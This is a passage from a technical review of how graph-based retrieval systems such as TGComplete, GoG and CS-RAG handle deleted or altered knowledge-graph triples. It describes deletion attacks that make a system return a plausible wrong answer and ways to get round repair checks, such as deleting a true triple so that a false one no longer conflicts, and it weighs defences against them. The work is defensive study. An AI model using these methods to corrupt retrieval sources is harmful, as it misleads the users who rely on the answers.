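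Many Freebase triples contain database codes or connect to an intermediate node that has no name in ordinary writing. Other facts are spread over several sentences or articles, or concern entities that few articles mention. Some passages that name both entities in a triple are misleading. For instance, when the researchers looked for text to support a triple recording that English is spoken in Cyprus, the only passage that mentioned both was about "James II of Cyprus".

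The search required a single article to contain both names and didn't combine evidence from several articles. It also left out tables and other websites. A broader search might find support for more of the triples.

The absence of a source is therefore weak evidence that a triple is false. Among the triples GoG added on CWQ, 96% of the correct ones and 96% of the incorrect ones lacked support in nearby text, so checking for support didn't help separate them. The paper credits TGComplete's higher accuracy to its checks, but the accuracy may come more from taking suggestions from Wikipedia instead of a model's memory. The paper also tests GoG with TGComplete's checks, but doesn't report how many of the remaining triples matched a deleted one.

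#### Why restoring triples rarely changed the answer

GoG's correct answers usually did not depend on the unsupported triples it added. Between 95% and 97% of them could be reached through genuine triples or came directly from the language model. On CWQ, the language model supplied about 30% of the correct answers without a complete path through the graph.

Accepting every triple that TGComplete rejected would have made the correct answer reachable for only 2.7% of the questions it got wrong on CWQ and 5.3% on WebQSP.

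These results may not apply to a deliberate attack. Random deletion often leaves another route to the answer, and the questions a system still gets right are the most likely to have such a route. Repair would matter more if an attacker had cut every route.

#### How a repair can add a false fact

TGComplete can accept a triple even if the language model is unsure that any passage supports it. An "uncertain" verdict contributes 0.39 to the score, so the system needs only another 0.11 from articles that mention both entities to accept the triple. But two entities can appear together often without having the relation in question, as Lyon and France do if the missing relation is "capital".

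The check for conflicts may not help, because it depends on the triples that remain. It covers relations that should have only one value, such as "capital". If the graph still contains (France, capital, Paris), TGComplete will reject (France, capital, Lyon). Once an attacker has deleted the Paris triple, the Lyon triple no longer conflicts with anything. If the system then accepted the Lyon triple, the same check would reject the Paris triple until the Lyon triple was removed.

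Language models can also be too lenient when they check their own work. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 judged that the sources fully supported 34% of the triples it had added through TGComplete, while a different model found full support for 14%. TGComplete uses the same model to suggest and check triples, although the researchers used a separate model to measure how well the sources supported them.

Using a restored triple for one answer is safer than writing it into the graph permanently. TGComplete records the passages behind each triple, so a person could review them before making the change permanent.

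### Searching the text when the graph falls short

A system that builds its graph from documents can consult those documents again without restoring a deleted triple. CS-RAG, described in *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, March 2026), is designed to do this when it finds no clear next step in the graph.

CS-RAG first has a language model divide the question into steps. For the question about the star of *A Kiss for Corliss*, it would look for the star and then for the post that person held. At each step, it collects matching triples, scores them and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then calculates the effective number of candidates:

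*N* = 1 / Σ *p*²

where *p* is each candidate's share. If one candidate has a share of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, *N* is about 1.2. If all three have equal shares, *N* is 3. When *N* is below a set limit, CS-RAG uses the candidates to continue to the next step. When it is above the limit, or there are no candidates, it searches the documents. The limit was between 1.5 and 2, depending on the set of questions.

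#### The missing-bridge test

Ma and colleagues damaged graphs that GPT-4o-mini had built from documents for three sets of 1,000 multi-hop questions each. To test missing information, they randomly selected between 10% and 50% of the triples and either deleted each one or removed a detail from it, such as a date. Near the question's entities, they gave priority to triples that connected one step to the next or used a relation from the question. They also ran a version that spread the damage across the whole graph.

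CS-RAG's F1 stayed almost level in every case, while the scores of the four competing systems fell, and fell faster when the damage was close to the question's entities.

This is good evidence that going back to the text can make up for missing triples, but it doesn't show how CS-RAG would perform under a pure deletion attack. Some of the changes removed only a date or another detail. The changes were also selected partly at random, and nobody searched for the most harmful set of triples. Most importantly, the source documents stayed intact. CS-RAG would have much less information for recovering missing triples if an attacker had edited the documents or if the graph had no source text.

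#### How much CS-RAG still uses the graph

Ma and colleagues also compared graphs built by five language models of different quality. On HotpotQA, CS-RAG scored an F1 of 69.8 with GPT-4o-mini's graph and 66.4 with one from a much smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B. HippoRAG2, a competing system, fell from 64.7 to 22.8.

CS-RAG did this largely by avoiding the weaker graph. It found a clear enough set of candidates for 61.5% of the steps in GPT-4o-mini's graph but only 15.6% in Qwen's, and it searched the text instead for the remaining steps.

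Using the text more often can even improve the answers. On HotpotQA, when Ma and colleagues lowered the limit so that CS-RAG used the graph for only 20% of the steps, F1 rose from 69.8 to 72.1, though retrieval took 3.2 seconds instead of 2.2. On 2WikiMultihopQA, relying this heavily on text lowered F1 from 71.0 to 66.2.

#### When one wrong candidate is left

CS-RAG's check measures only whether one candidate stands out. If only one candidate remains, it always passes, even if it is wrong, because its share and *N* are both 1.

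A deletion can create this situation. Suppose a film has triples for its star and for a supporting actor, and the system can't easily tell which relation fits the question. With both triples present, their scores might be close enough to trigger a search of the text. If an attacker deletes the star's triple, the supporting actor is the only candidate left, and CS-RAG may continue to the next step with the wrong person.

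Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CS-RAG can accept a lone wrong candidate. They found that the evidence supported at least one accepted candidate in 82.5% to 95.2% of cases, depending on the graph and question set, and none in the rest. The graphs had not been deliberately damaged, so the error rate after a targeted deletion could be higher.

### Which checks would catch a plausible wrong answer

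Deletions are hardest to notice when they replace one reasonable answer with another. In the earlier example, deleting the length of a 1,000 km river made the system return a 900 km river as the longest. The query still works, and the triple behind the new answer is true, so checking only the answer and its evidence would not reveal the error.

The table shows how different defences would handle this deletion:

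| Defence | Would it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|
| Compare the graph with an earlier copy | Yes, if the earlier copy has the missing length |
| Check the source of the answer | No, because the 900 km length has a genuine source |
| Require every river to have a length | Yes, if the graph still identifies the entity as a river |
| Look for a missing inverse | No, because a length has no matching triple in reverse |
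| Keep another route to the answer | Only if the query also reads the other route |
| Ask a second source | Yes, if it has the correct answer and the system compares the two |
| Decline when the graph has no answer | No, because the graph still returns one |

#### Comparing versions

Comparing versions is the most general of these defences because it finds the missing triple whatever the question is, but it is hard to decide which removals are harmful. Wikidata's detection systems, which examine the difference between two versions of an item, have had the most testing on this problem. The operator of a private graph could review removals by hand if there are few. The earlier copy has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. Restoring that copy automatically could bring back errors that someone had deliberately removed.

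#### Checking sources and applying rules

Checking sources works better against false additions than against deletions, because a deleted triple is no longer there to check. An operator could instead extract triples from the documents again and look for any that the graph lacks. But language models may extract different triples each time, so some of the differences would be harmless. None of the studies discussed here tested whether this method finds deliberate deletions.

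Rules can find some missing facts without comparing the graph to an earlier copy. If the graph lists Marie Curie as Irène Joliot-Curie's mother but doesn't list Irène as Marie's child, software can flag the missing inverse. It can also flag a country with no capital listed. These checks work only where the operator knows what a complete record should contain. A director can have any number of films, so deleting one of several wouldn't violate a rule that requires at least one.

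The experiments on BRINK and embedding models show that software can find useful rules, but those studies didn't use the rules to detect attacks. Adding every fact that a rule predicts would be risky, because about a quarter of the predictions from the rule that infers nationality from birthplace were wrong or missing from the graph. A rule like this is more useful for finding triples to review than for adding them automatically.

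#### Other routes and second sources

A SPARQL query could use a second route to an answer, such as a person's birthplace when their nationality is missing. This would recover some answers after a deletion, but it would also give some people born abroad the wrong nationality. If both routes are available, comparing their answers is safer than using the second only when the first fails.

A second source may not catch the error either. TGComplete and CS-RAG turn to text when the graph seems to lack something, so a query that wrongly returns the 900 km river might never trigger a search. To catch that mistake, the system would have to consult the second source even when the graph gives an answer. If the two disagreed, it could warn the user or decline to answer. None of these studies measured how well this would work against deletion attacks or how often it would raise false alarms.

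The two sources also need to be independent. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, so querying both offers little protection against a bad Wikipedia edit. Wikidata isn't fully independent of Wikipedia either, because some Wikipedia pages display its content. Heindorf and colleagues found that vandals sometimes targeted the Wikidata items that generate parts of important Wikipedia pages. A second source can also introduce errors, and the insertion attacks in *RAG Safety* show that some systems will accept a false triple they retrieve.

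#### Declining to answer

Declining to answer is useful when a deletion leaves nothing behind, but making the answer disappear may be all the attacker wanted.

TGComplete doesn't add a triple if it can't find enough support for it, but the language model can still answer the question from memory.

A simple check on the answer's type could catch some errors. For example, software could have rejected "Ontario" and "London" as Justin Bieber's country of birth, because neither is a country. The 900 km river would pass this check, since it is a river and its length is correct.

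Pokharel and colleagues suggest cleaning the graph, detecting anomalies and planning queries more robustly, but leave all three for future work. A next test would be to run LoSA against systems with and without these defences, using superlative questions as well as simple lookups, and to count correct, empty and wrong answers separately.
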